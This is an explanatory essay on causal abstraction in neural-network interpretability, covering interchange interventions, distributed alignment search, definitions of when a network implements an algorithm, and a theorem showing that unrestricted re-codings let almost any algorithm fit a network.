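# When a High-Level Causal Model Is the Right Description of What a Neural Network Computes

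## Networks, causal models and the test by intervention

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Researchers often claim that a network "implements" some algorithm. For example, they might claim that it adds numbers digit by digit, or that it answers a multiple-choice question by finding the position of the right option and then looking up the label at that position. To support such a claim, they write the algorithm as a small causal model, change parts of the network while it runs, and check whether the small model predicts what happens. The theory behind this check is called causal abstraction. It also bears on the older question in the philosophy of mind of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation.

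### What full access to a network leaves open

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, and a fixed rule computes each list from the one before it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines a network this way, as a sequence of functions that runs from the input to a set of probabilities over possible outputs. The places that hold the numbers are called units, or neurons. In the simplest networks, each unit multiplies every number in the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs match the right answers. Because nobody writes the algorithm that the network ends up using, there is no written version to consult.

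Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in an artificial neural network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what work would remain before anyone could explain thought if a science of the mind had unlimited power to record and alter neural activity. Researchers who study artificial networks are already roughly in that position, and a good deal of work remains. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) explain that the low-level causal facts about a network are, in an obvious sense, all known, since weights and activations account for every output, but this account gives a person no grasp of the principles at work. Someone with a complete log of the voltages in a computer's processor would have the same difficulty recognizing that the machine was sorting a list.

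### A task about sameness

The problem is easier to manage in a small task such as hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The answer is therefore yes for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but no for A, B, C, C, where only the second pair matches.

Psychologists have long used versions of this task, which David Premack introduced in 1983, to test abstract thought, because it requires judging a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, that pigeons have not shown success, and that two-year-old children succeed only with some explicit symbolic help. Some neural networks generalise properly on such tasks, although some psychologists argued that none ever could. This raises the question of how the successful networks do it.

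The obvious way to do it is to check whether the left two objects are the same, check whether the right two are the same, and compare the results. Call the four objects A1 to A4. Let B1 be 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, let B2 be 1 if A3 equals A4 and 0 otherwise, and let the output C be 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise.

This is already a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, together with a rule for each variable that fixes its value from the values of others. Here C depends on B1 and B2, which depend on the inputs. To run the model, one sets the inputs, computes B1 and B2, and then computes C. The model is causal, and not just a compact way of writing a function, because it also determines the results of interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and overrides the rule that normally fixes it. If someone holds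 B2 at 1, for example, C takes the value of B1, whatever the values of A3 and A4.

A neural network fits the same definition, with its units as the variables and its weights supplying the rules. The following network solves the task for objects of two kinds, coded 0 and 1. It is adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for their 2025 paper. The adapted version has thirteen variables: four inputs X1 to X4, two layers of four units each, and an output Y. In the rules, max(0, n) means n if n is positive and zero otherwise.

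- **First layer:** H1 = max(0, X1 − X2); H2 = max(0, X2 − X1); H3 = max(0, X3 − X4); H4 = max(0, X4 − X3)
- **Second layer:** K1 = max(0, H1 + H2 − H3 − H4); K2 = max(0, H3 + H4 − H1 − H2); K3 = H1 + H2; K4 = H3 + H4
- **Output:** Y = max(0, K1 + K2 − 0.99 × K3 − 0.99 × K4), where zero stands for the answer 1 and anything above zero for the answer 0

We can intervene on this model just as on the small one, for example by setting H3 to 5 and computing the values that depend on it. We now have two causal models of very different sizes. The small one is the high-level model, the proposed description of what the network computes. Both models give the right answer on all sixteen possible inputs, but this is weak evidence for the description, because a lookup table with sixteen entries would do the same without containing B1 or B2. We need to test whether something inside the network has the causal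 role of B1.

### One swap, worked by hand

Under these rules, H1 and H2 are both zero when the left pair matches, and one of them is positive when it doesn't. We can therefore hypothesize that these two units together correspond to B1.

The usual way to test this is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input (the base) but sets part of it to the value that part would have had on another input (the source). Many papers call this "activation patching". One reason to take the value from a source input, instead of making one up, is that the part actually takes that value on some input.

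Suppose the base input is 0, 0, 1, 0. Its left pair is the same and its right pair is different, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0, and the answer, C, is 0. The source input is 1, 0, 0, 0, whose left pair is different, so its B1 is 0. The high-level model predicts that if we keep the base input but set B1 to the source's value of 0, C must change to 1, because B1 and B2 are now both 0.

The corresponding operation in the network is to run it on the base input, replace the values of H1 and H2 with those they had on the source input, and compute the later layers as usual.

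| Run | Input | H1, H2 | H3, H4 | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base with the source's H1 and H2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answer changes to 1, as predicted. Neither input gives that answer on its own, so the swap cannot have just copied a finished answer from the source. It must have changed something that the rest of the network then combined with its information about the right pair. A correlation would not establish this. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that a separate classifier that reads a property off a network's activations shows only that the property is present there, whereas the causal claim is that the network uses it.

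Still, one success proves little, because a wrong match can pass by luck. Suppose a researcher had wrongly matched B1 with H3 and H4. On the same base and source, that swap also changes the answer to 1, as predicted, because it makes both pairs count as same. With the source 1, 0, 1, 0, however, the wrong match fails. The high-level model again predicts 1, but the swap replaces H3 and H4 with the values they already had, so the answer stays at 0.

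The test therefore needs many trials and a score. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. The network above has 16 possible inputs and so 256 combinations of base and source. When B1 is mapped to H1 and H2, all 256 swaps match the prediction, and the IIA is 1. When B1 is mapped to H3 and H4, exactly half match, the rate expected by chance. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note.

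A full test would also swap B2, and swap both variables at once from two different sources. For a larger hand-built network with three shapes in place of two, *Causal Abstraction* counts 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 combinations for a swap from one source and 531,441 for a swap from two. The paper's code confirms that the high-level model is right in every case. A language model takes sentences as inputs, so no one can test every combination, and the IIA is an estimate from a sample. A high score on one collection of prompts therefore does not establish that the score would be high on another.

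### Finding where to make the swap

In a hand-built network, one can read off which part corresponds to B1. But for a network of similar design that learned the task from examples, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write that looking at the weights "provides no insight" into whether it implements the algorithm. Trained networks tend to spread a piece of information over many units, and each unit helps represent several pieces.

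*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example of a network that encodes a variable even though no single hidden unit stands for it. The network has two hidden units and computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its first unit holds 0.94p − 0.34q, its second holds 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. The high-level model has one variable for p and another for q. Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Replacing the base value of p with the source value should give "true". Replacing the first hidden unit's value instead gives a sum of about 1.54, which is "false", and the second unit does not stand for p either. The hidden layer still contains both values, because it is the input plane rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back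 makes one axis p and the other q. Swapping the value along the p axis gives hidden units that sum to about 1.88, so the output is "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in the same paper, looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions to allot to each high-level variable. Starting from an arbitrary rotation of that layer's activations, the method runs the network on the base and source inputs, rotates both sets of activations, replaces the allotted coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this over many thousands of swaps. The search changes only the rotation, which sets the directions along which to swap; the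 network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. Because the high-level model's prediction is the training target, the researcher has to propose an algorithm before the search can begin.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on networks they had trained to perfect accuracy on hierarchical equality. In one with 16 units per layer, DAS found directions in the first layer for B1 and B2 with an IIA of 1.00. Searching over groups of neighbouring units gave a best score of 0.60, barely better than chance, and forcing the learned solution back onto individual units gave 0.73. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same swaps that trained the rotation, although a single rotation trained on 640,000 examples can't memorise much. In the second layer the IIA never rose above 0.67, presumably because the network has begun to merge the two relations by then.

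The same procedure is now common on language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a Llama model that reasons about cyclic concepts. Muratore and Mathis give an example from multiple-choice questions. The base prompt is a question about the colour of coconuts, with four colours labelled X, C, P and A, and the second option is right. The source is another question with different labels, and its fourth option is right. If the chosen directions carry the position of the right option, swapping them should make the model answer A instead of C. The source's labels do not include A, so the model could not produce that answer by copying a label from the source.

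### When two models pass

The test can reject a proposed model. In the 2023 experiments, Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried a high-level model that solves the task perfectly. Its only intermediate variable records which object comes first, and the final step does all the comparing. IIA stayed close to 0.5 in every layer, so the network does not seem to use a representation of that object's identity as the model requires, at least not one the method could find.

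Another of their alternatives did much better. It computes B1 but has no B2, and its final step compares B1 directly with the two objects on the right. In a network with 32 units per layer, this model and the one with both variables each reached 0.99. Both can be true, because the first is the second with a step left out. A tie may be more of a problem when the models posit entirely different steps. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which many algorithms fit one network, and they prove that nearly any algorithm can be made to fit if there are no limits on how one re-codes the activations.

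Muratore and Mathis observe that IIA uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention, and doesn't examine the model's variables, the arrows between them or its rules. Those are the parts that distinguish one algorithm from another. Yet researchers often treat a high score as conclusive. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for instance, takes high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. If two high-level models score equally well, is one of them the right description of what the network computes, and what would make it so?

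## What it is for a network to implement an algorithm

A high IIA is evidence that a network implements an algorithm, but it does not define implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that the mathematical theory of computation does not cover how an abstract computation relates to a physical system that carries it out. One philosophical proposal, which David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, requires the causal relations among the system's parts to mirror the structure of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard keep this proposal and use causal abstraction to define the mirroring precisely.

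### Two routes to the same result

Let N be the network and M the high-level model. Two maps connect them. The map τ turns a complete list of N's values into values for M's variables, and the map ω turns an intervention on N into an intervention on M. Write Run(N, i) for the values that all of N's variables take when N runs under intervention i. Then M is an exact transformation of N, under these two maps, if

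τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(M, ω(i))

for every intervention i to which ω applies. On the left, one changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the change first, makes it in the high-level model and runs that. The two routes must end in the same place. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, since it sets the input variables, so the equation covers ordinary runs as well as altered ones.

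Both maps may be partial, so some network values and some interventions may have no translation. They must also be surjective, meaning that every setting of M's variables, and every intervention on M under consideration, must have a counterpart in N. Finally, ω must respect inclusion. If one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold of their translations.

### Grouping units and merging their values

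Exact transformation puts no limit on how τ combines the network's values. Constructive abstraction does. For each variable X of M, choose a set of network variables, Π_X, so that no two sets overlap; N may have variables left over, which M ignores. Then choose a map π_X from the values of the variables in Π_X to the values of X. Together these choices fix τ:

value of X = π_X(values of the variables in Π_X)

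They also determine ω, which applies only to interventions that set whole groups of variables at once. M is a constructive abstraction of N if the resulting pair of maps satisfies the equation for exact transformation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such abstraction breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

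The hand-built equality network illustrates all three. Let s = H1 + H2 and t = H3 + H4. Then s is 0 if the left pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and the same holds for t and the right pair.

First drop the second layer and connect the first directly to the output. Since K1 + K2 is the absolute difference between s and t, while K3 is s and K4 is t, the output rule becomes

Y = max(0, |s − t| − 0.99s − 0.99t).

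Next, we merge H1 and H2 into one variable, whose possible values on actual inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Last, we merge the values, so that (0, 0) becomes B1 = 1 and the other two become B1 = 0, because the answer doesn't depend on which of two unequal objects is larger. H3 and H4 become B2 in the same way. An output of zero becomes C = 1, and any output above zero becomes C = 0.

| Input | Left pair | Right pair | s, t | Weighted sum | Y | Answer |
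|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | same | same | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | different | different | 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | different | same | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | same | different | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The four inputs cover every combination of s and t, and the output depends on nothing else. So C is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2, whether the first-layer values came from the current input or from a swap. This proves the result for all such interventions without sampling.

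The output's weights on K3 and K4 need to be negative. Geiger, Harding and Icard print them as 0.99, which must be a slip, because positive weights would give the wrong answer, 1.98, for the second input in the table. The corresponding formula in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts both terms, and in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* Geiger sets the two weights to −0.999999 in the code for a larger version of the network.

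To check the equation for one intervention, take the input 0, 1, 1, 1 and set H1 and H2 to 0. H3 and H4 are already 0, so the whole second layer is 0 and so is Y. Translating these values gives B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1. Translating the intervention instead gives "set B1 to 1". The high-level model then computes B2 = 1 from the right pair and C = 1 from B1 and B2, which is the same result. Unlike IIA, this comparison includes B2 as well as C.

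Geiger, Harding and Icard merge values by defining B1 as 1 whenever H1 and H2 are equal, which correctly counts (0, 0) as a match but also counts (1, 1) as one. No input produces (1, 1), since the first object cannot be both larger and smaller than the second, but an intervention could set the units to it. If the right pair matches, s is then 2, t is 0, and the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network's answer is 0. The high-level model, with B1 and B2 both at 1, predicts 1. The abstraction still holds if the map for B1 leaves (1, 1) undefined, as the definition allows. An exact fit therefore holds for a stated set of interventions, which here set the units only to values they take on some input.

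### Re-coding before grouping

In trained networks, where each unit helps carry several pieces of information, grouping is usually not enough, so the theory allows a translation first. A translation is an invertible re-coding of the network's variables: each setting of the old variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the new ones. If F applies all of N's rules to a setting of the old variables, the rules of the translated network are

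F*(w) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(w))),

where w is a setting of the new variables and τ⁻¹ is the re-coding in reverse. One decodes w, applies the old rules and encodes the result. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that the translated network is always an exact transformation of the original.

This result depends on a wider notion of intervention. The two hidden units described earlier hold 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q. To set p to 1 and leave q alone, one must give them the values 0.94 − 0.34q and 0.34 + 0.94q. These values vary with q, so they depend on what the network would have computed without the intervention. Setting one variable of the translated network thus means replacing the rules of several units with new rules that use the old ones. Geiger and his co-authors call any operation that turns old rules into new ones an interventional.

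A rewriting of the rules must meet two requirements to count as setting a variable. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and when two operations target the same variable, the result must be the same as applying only the second. Replacing the tens digit of a number meets both. If a rule would give 347, the operation "make the tens digit 9" gives 397, and a later "make it 2" gives 327. A change to the units digit can come before or after. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 fails the second requirement, because two flips restore the original value instead of giving the same result as one. The operations that come with a translation always meet both requirements.

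Requiring an invertible map can be too restrictive. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) describe a network that encodes three concepts as three directions in a two-dimensional space. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so no rotation gives each concept its own axis. Englberger and Dhami handle this case with a looser mathematical relation than an invertible map.

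### The definition and its causal assumption

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a network N implements an algorithm M, relative to a chosen class of admissible translations, if some translation in the class turns N into a model of which M is a constructive abstraction. They first state this as a necessary condition, under the slogan "No Computation without Abstraction", which is compatible with the view of philosophers who also require the system's states to represent something. Later they say they are inclined to accept it as an analysis of implementation.

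The hand-built equality network meets the condition without re-coding, whereas the trained ones needed a rotation. The definition requires an exact match, but a graded version covers networks that fall short. There are several related definitions of abstraction, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus on which suits which situation. They add a stricter one that requires each rule of the high-level model to correspond to its own part of the low-level model. Under that definition, agreement about the effects of interventions on the model as a whole is not enough.

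The account assumes that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt the view that explaining an outcome means identifying what makes a difference to it, which lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An algorithm must therefore have variables that someone could set. A Turing machine qualifies if its tape cells are the variables and an intervention holds a cell at some symbol. A mathematical definition of a function does not qualify, because it specifies only which output goes with each input.

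Geiger, Harding and Icard name Gualtiero Piccinini among those who reject this assumption. In *Physical Computation* (2015), Piccinini holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to transform its states according to a rule, whatever the states are made of. On this view, matching a model's causal structure is not enough to make a system compute. A storm's causal structure also matches some model, but computing is not the storm's function. Piccinini also denies that computation requires representation, so his extra condition differs from the one the slogan allows for.

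This disagreement has limited effect for a network trained to judge sameness. Such a network plausibly has the function of giving right answers, because training selected it for that. But training on answers rewards any method that gets them right, so this function alone cannot determine the intermediate steps. The mechanist's interest in parts may matter more, because it would require an algorithm's variables to correspond to working components of the network.

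A different objection is that some computational explanations are not causal. Chirimuuta, in *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience*, argues this for certain explanations that appeal to efficient coding, which account for how neurons respond by showing that the responses carry information efficiently. Another candidate is the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof explains why every attempt fails, and there is no variable one could set to make an attempt succeed. These examples count against the claim that all computational explanation is causal. They are much weaker against the definition of implementation, because they explain why a system computes as it does, or why no system could compute something, rather than which algorithm a particular network runs. On that question, the causal reading has a good deal in its favour. Richmond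 (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, makes the related argument that computational explanations of brains are useful because they help scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and that one can see why without a metaphysics of computation.

### A circuit that never computes the right equality

The harder problem is which translations to admit. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate it with a second circuit, M*, for the equality task. M* has the same inputs A1 to A4 as M, two intermediate variables D1 and D2, and the output C. Its rules are:

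- **D1** is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- **D2** is the final answer, computed in one step from all four inputs.
- **C** is a copy of D2.

M* always gives the correct answer, but none of its variables records whether the right pair matches. D1 records whether the left pair matches, but nothing depends on D1.

Without a re-coding, M is not a constructive abstraction of M*. B1 would have to come from D1, the only intermediate variable that determines whether the left pair matches. B2 would then have to come from D2, but D2 does not determine whether the right pair matches, because it is 1 both when the two pairs match and when they both differ. Intervention tests also show the mismatch. With B1 mapped to D1, none of the 256 possible swaps changes the output of M*, whereas M predicts a change whenever base and source differ in B1. The outputs of M and M* therefore disagree on half of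 the swaps.

Now suppose we allow a translation that keeps D1, C and the inputs unchanged and replaces D2 with a variable that is 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise.

| Left pair | Right pair | D1 | D2 | New variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new variable is 1 exactly when the right pair matches, so it behaves as B2. The re-coding is invertible because comparing D1 with the new variable recovers D2. The translated circuit has the same rules as M. B1 and B2 each compare one pair, and C, formerly a copy of D2, now compares B1 with B2.

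Interventions can be translated too. In the earlier example, the base 0, 0, 1, 0 gives D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, which translates to B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. The source 1, 0, 0, 0 gives B1 = 0. When we put that value into the base and translate back, D1 becomes 0, and D2 becomes 1 because B1 and B2 are now equal. The output changes to 1, as M predicts, and all 256 swaps now succeed. In terms of M*, setting B1 to 0 means setting D1 to 0 and giving D2 a new rule that makes it 1 if A3 and A4 differ and 0 otherwise.

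Geiger, Harding and Icard incline towards saying that M* implements M, at least in a minimal sense, though they concede that one might feel strongly that it does not. For every intervention on M there is an operation on M* with the corresponding effect, and these operations combine as settings of separate variables should. Someone who knew the translation could use M as a complete guide to controlling M*. They attribute the contrary intuition to expectations about good explanation, which they think requires more than implementation does, in particular success in predicting what a system will do on new inputs.

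There is a case for the other answer. The last step of M compares two equalities, whereas the last step of M* copies a value and the translation does the comparing. Part of the algorithm has therefore moved from the circuit into the code used to read it. It is also odd to say that M* represents the sameness of the left pair. D1 carries information about that pair, but the circuit doesn't use it, and use is one of Geiger, Harding and Icard's own criteria for representation. To keep the claim, they have to say that an operation on the circuit, rather than any of its states, represents the sameness.

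The intuition against M* also depends on how finely one describes it. M* states D2's rule as a single step and leaves open how a physical copy would carry it out. If the copy used a gate for each pair and a third gate to compare their results, a more detailed description would contain the right equality, and M would be a good account of that part of the device. If the copy instead looked up the answer in a table with sixteen rows, a more detailed description would not contain that equality.

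Restricting the class of translations changes whether M* implements M. Suppose we allow only linear re-codings of D1 and D2, such as rotations, and count C as 1 when the copied value is above a single cut-off. After a swap, the value of D2 is then the sum of a contribution from the coordinate for B1 and one from the coordinate for B2. Call the first contribution p1 or p0, according to whether B1 is 1 or 0, and the second q1 or q0, according to B2. M requires p1 + q1 and p0 + q0 to be above the cut-off, and p1 + q0 and p0 + q1 not to be. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two, so M* does not implement M under these conditions. The argument does not apply to the hand-built network, because that network compares the two equalities itself in the layers after the swap.

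So M* implements M if the re-coding may include a comparison, but not if it must be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that with no restriction on the re-coding, nearly any network implements nearly any algorithm. The re-coding with the comparison is invertible, so it also turns M back into M*, which means the circuit with two equalities also implements the circuit with one. Yet changing only the variable for the left equality reverses the answer in M and has no effect in M*. Both descriptions can be correct only because "changing the variable for the left equality" refers to a different physical operation under each.

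## Why unrestricted mappings make every algorithm fit

Philosophers had already run into this problem. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested, roughly, that a physical system runs a program if one can match its states to the program's so that the transitions agree. In 1988 he argued that almost anything meets this condition, and John Searle argued similarly in 1992.

### Rocks, walls and programs

Suppose a program has two states, A and B, and runs A, B, A, B. A rock warms and cools and never stays exactly the same, so at four successive moments it is in four different physical states, r1 to r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock passes through A, B, A, B, and so it runs the program. The same method works for any sequence of states. Searle used the example of a wall, whose molecules move in so many ways that some pattern among them would match a word-processing program.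 If everything runs every program, we learn nothing about a brain from being told that it runs a particular one.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also determines what would have happened from states it never entered, whereas the matching for the rock covers only the run that took place. He saw that this requirement is too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached would meet it. Each combination of dial setting and time is a different physical state, so one can assign the program's run from a different starting state to each setting. He therefore proposed that the system's parts must mirror the computation, with each program state treated as a list of values and each value assigned its own part of the system.

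Causal abstraction includes both demands, since its variables are parts and its interventions test what would have happened. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that this does not prevent triviality if the translation is unconstrained, and they read Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality argument.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns a network and an algorithm for the same task. It admits every translation that works layer by layer, and the swaps may also take values from runs that earlier swaps have altered. Sutter and colleagues prove that some translation makes the algorithm fit the network exactly, given five premises:

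- One could list the possible inputs, although the list may be infinitely long.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable, in the right order, and a spare unit in every layer.
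- The network solves the task.

The equality task, which has sixteen inputs, shows how the proof works. Suppose a network solves the task and has a layer of four units with a different activation pattern for each input. We can number the inputs by reading them as binary, so that 0, 0, 1, 0 is input 2 and 1, 0, 0, 0 is input 8. We then re-code the layer so that input 2 gives the list (2, 2, 2, 2) and input 8 gives (8, 8, 8, 8). Every coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can reserve the first for B1 and the second for B2, and leave the other two unused. To find B1, we take the input identified by the first coordinate and check whether its left pair matches.

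Swapping B1 from input 8 into input 2 gives (8, 2, 2, 2). No input produces this list, so we are free to choose which activations it stands for. The left pair differs in input 8 and the right pair differs in input 2, so the algorithm's answer after the swap is 1. We therefore let (8, 2, 2, 2) stand for activations that the rest of the network maps to 1. If we do this for every mixed list, and never use the same activations twice, every swap gives the algorithm's answer.

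The full proof repeats this layer by layer for a possibly infinite list of inputs. There are always enough real numbers to give each pattern of activations its own label in every coordinate. There are also enough activation settings to assign to the mixed lists, because small changes to the activations change the output probabilities only slightly. Any setting that makes one answer clearly the most probable is therefore surrounded by others that do the same. The spare coordinate passes the complete record to the next layer, which can then be re-coded in the same way.

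The network only has to put different inputs into different internal states and be able to produce each answer. The translation carries out the comparison, as it did for the circuit M*, but now it can do so for any algorithm that solves the task. The rock with a clock and a dial works for the same reason. Once every history leaves the system in a different state, one can label those states in any way.

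### How far the premises hold

The premise that the inputs can be listed holds for text, which consists of finite strings from a finite set of symbols, and for digital images. It fails for networks whose inputs are arbitrary real numbers, though this hardly matters on a computer, where every number has finitely many digits. But finite precision is a problem for another step of the proof, which encodes the identity of a whole input in one number. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so the construction as written does not work for a real language model. A version that spread the encoding over several units might work for a limited set of inputs.

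The result depends most on the premise that no layer loses information, and the hand-built equality network violates it. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set all four units of its first layer to zero. In the high-level model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, swapping that variable's value from 1, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 0, 0 makes the left pair differ and changes the answer to 0. In the network, the two inputs produce the same hidden activations, so swapping any re-coded part of them changes nothing and the answer stays at 1. No re-coding of the hidden layers can make this algorithm fit, and in general, when a network discards information, some algorithms fail even if the mapping is unrestricted.

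A network can give different inputs the same internal values if it replaces negative numbers with zero or has a narrow layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, keep all inputs distinct with probability one when their weights are random. Two inputs would collide only if some weight had one exact value, and a weight drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of taking that value. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, without rounding, and covers networks before training. For their small trained networks, they looked for collisions among 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated the check with ten random seeds, and found none.

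The remaining premises are easier to meet. A language model with a very large vocabulary may be unable to make certain tokens its most probable output, but earlier work that Sutter and colleagues cite suggests this is rare in practice. A large network has enough room for a small algorithm.

The theorem applies only when the network and the algorithm both solve the task, so it does not imply that a network that judges sameness is running a chess program. Putnam and Searle made broader claims. Still, we can already tell from behaviour which algorithms give the right answers, and researchers study the network's internals to choose among them. If mappings are unrestricted, all of those algorithms fit the network, so finding that one fits is no reason to choose it over the others.

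A defender of Chalmers could require the parts to be physical, such as particular groups of units. This would block the construction, but it would also rule out the trained equality networks, in which distributed alignment search found B1 and B2 only after a rotation.

### Training the maps

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for translations of three kinds. The identity map leaves the units as they are, and the search only picks which units to swap. The linear map is essentially a rotation, as in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, meaning that each of its steps can be undone exactly. Adding layers or units allows more complicated re-codings. The researchers trained the maps on one set of swaps and measured IIA on another.

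The hierarchical equality experiments used trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, and each object was a list of four numbers. With linear maps, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, both for the model with B1 and B2 and for the one with B1 alone. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, both models scored close to 1 in every layer. The more powerful map thus removed the drop, which had looked like evidence about where the network holds the two equalities and where it has merged them. Even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% by chance.

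In another of their tasks, the input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm computes "left and middle both match" and "middle and right both match", then checks whether either holds. Another computes "middle matches" and "left or right matches", then checks whether both hold. These are rival descriptions because neither algorithm's intermediate values can always be worked out from the other's. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to hold one or the other algorithm's intermediate values in the second layer, so they knew which description was right. With linear maps, the right algorithm scored perfectly at that layer, while its rival scored about 0.75 in one case and 0.65 in the other. With reversible networks as the maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same, so the test no longer identified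 the one that had been trained in.

The largest experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", and the language model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues made the swaps in the middle layer, using half of its dimensions.

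Of the four model sizes (31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), only the two largest learn this task. Yet untrained models of all four sizes reached perfect IIA when the map was a reversible network. Oddly, the fully trained models of the two smallest sizes scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of such small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract.

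In training snapshots of the largest model, IIA depended on the map. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network used as the map gave near-perfect IIA at every snapshot, including the one before any training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. The linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map tracks what the model has learned, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may be learning part of the task too.

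These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task, as an untrained network does not. An untrained network can still score 100% because almost every test swap combines two different inputs, and the trained map can send each combination to activations that happen to give the required answer. Swapping an input with itself still produces the network's own wrong answers. The definition of implementation covers ordinary runs too, so an untrained Pythia model does not implement the algorithm under any translation. Its perfect IIA results from a flaw in the measure, which mostly samples swaps between different inputs. The theorem applies to networks that get every ordinary run right, so it reveals a flaw in the definition itself.

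### Where the search failed

The high-level model that stores the first object's identity stayed at an IIA of about 50% under all three kinds of map. According to the theorem, a suitable map should exist if the trained network meets the premises, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why training did not find one. When trained on 1,280,000 swaps, the reversible network could not exceed an IIA of 55% even on those same swaps. When trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on them. It therefore had enough capacity to memorise the small set but not the full one.

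They also measured how far apart the network keeps its activations. In the third layer, the smallest distance they found between inputs that agree on both equalities was about 0.0003, against 0.015 for inputs that disagree on at least one. Among the raw inputs, the corresponding distances were 0.085 and 0.16. The first object's identity can still be recovered from the activations, since no two inputs produce the same ones, but it is encoded in tiny differences. The theorem holds however small those differences are, but their size matters a great deal when a map has to be trained. This seems to me to favour the test in practice, because even with a powerful but finite map, it rejected an algorithm that the network had little need for.

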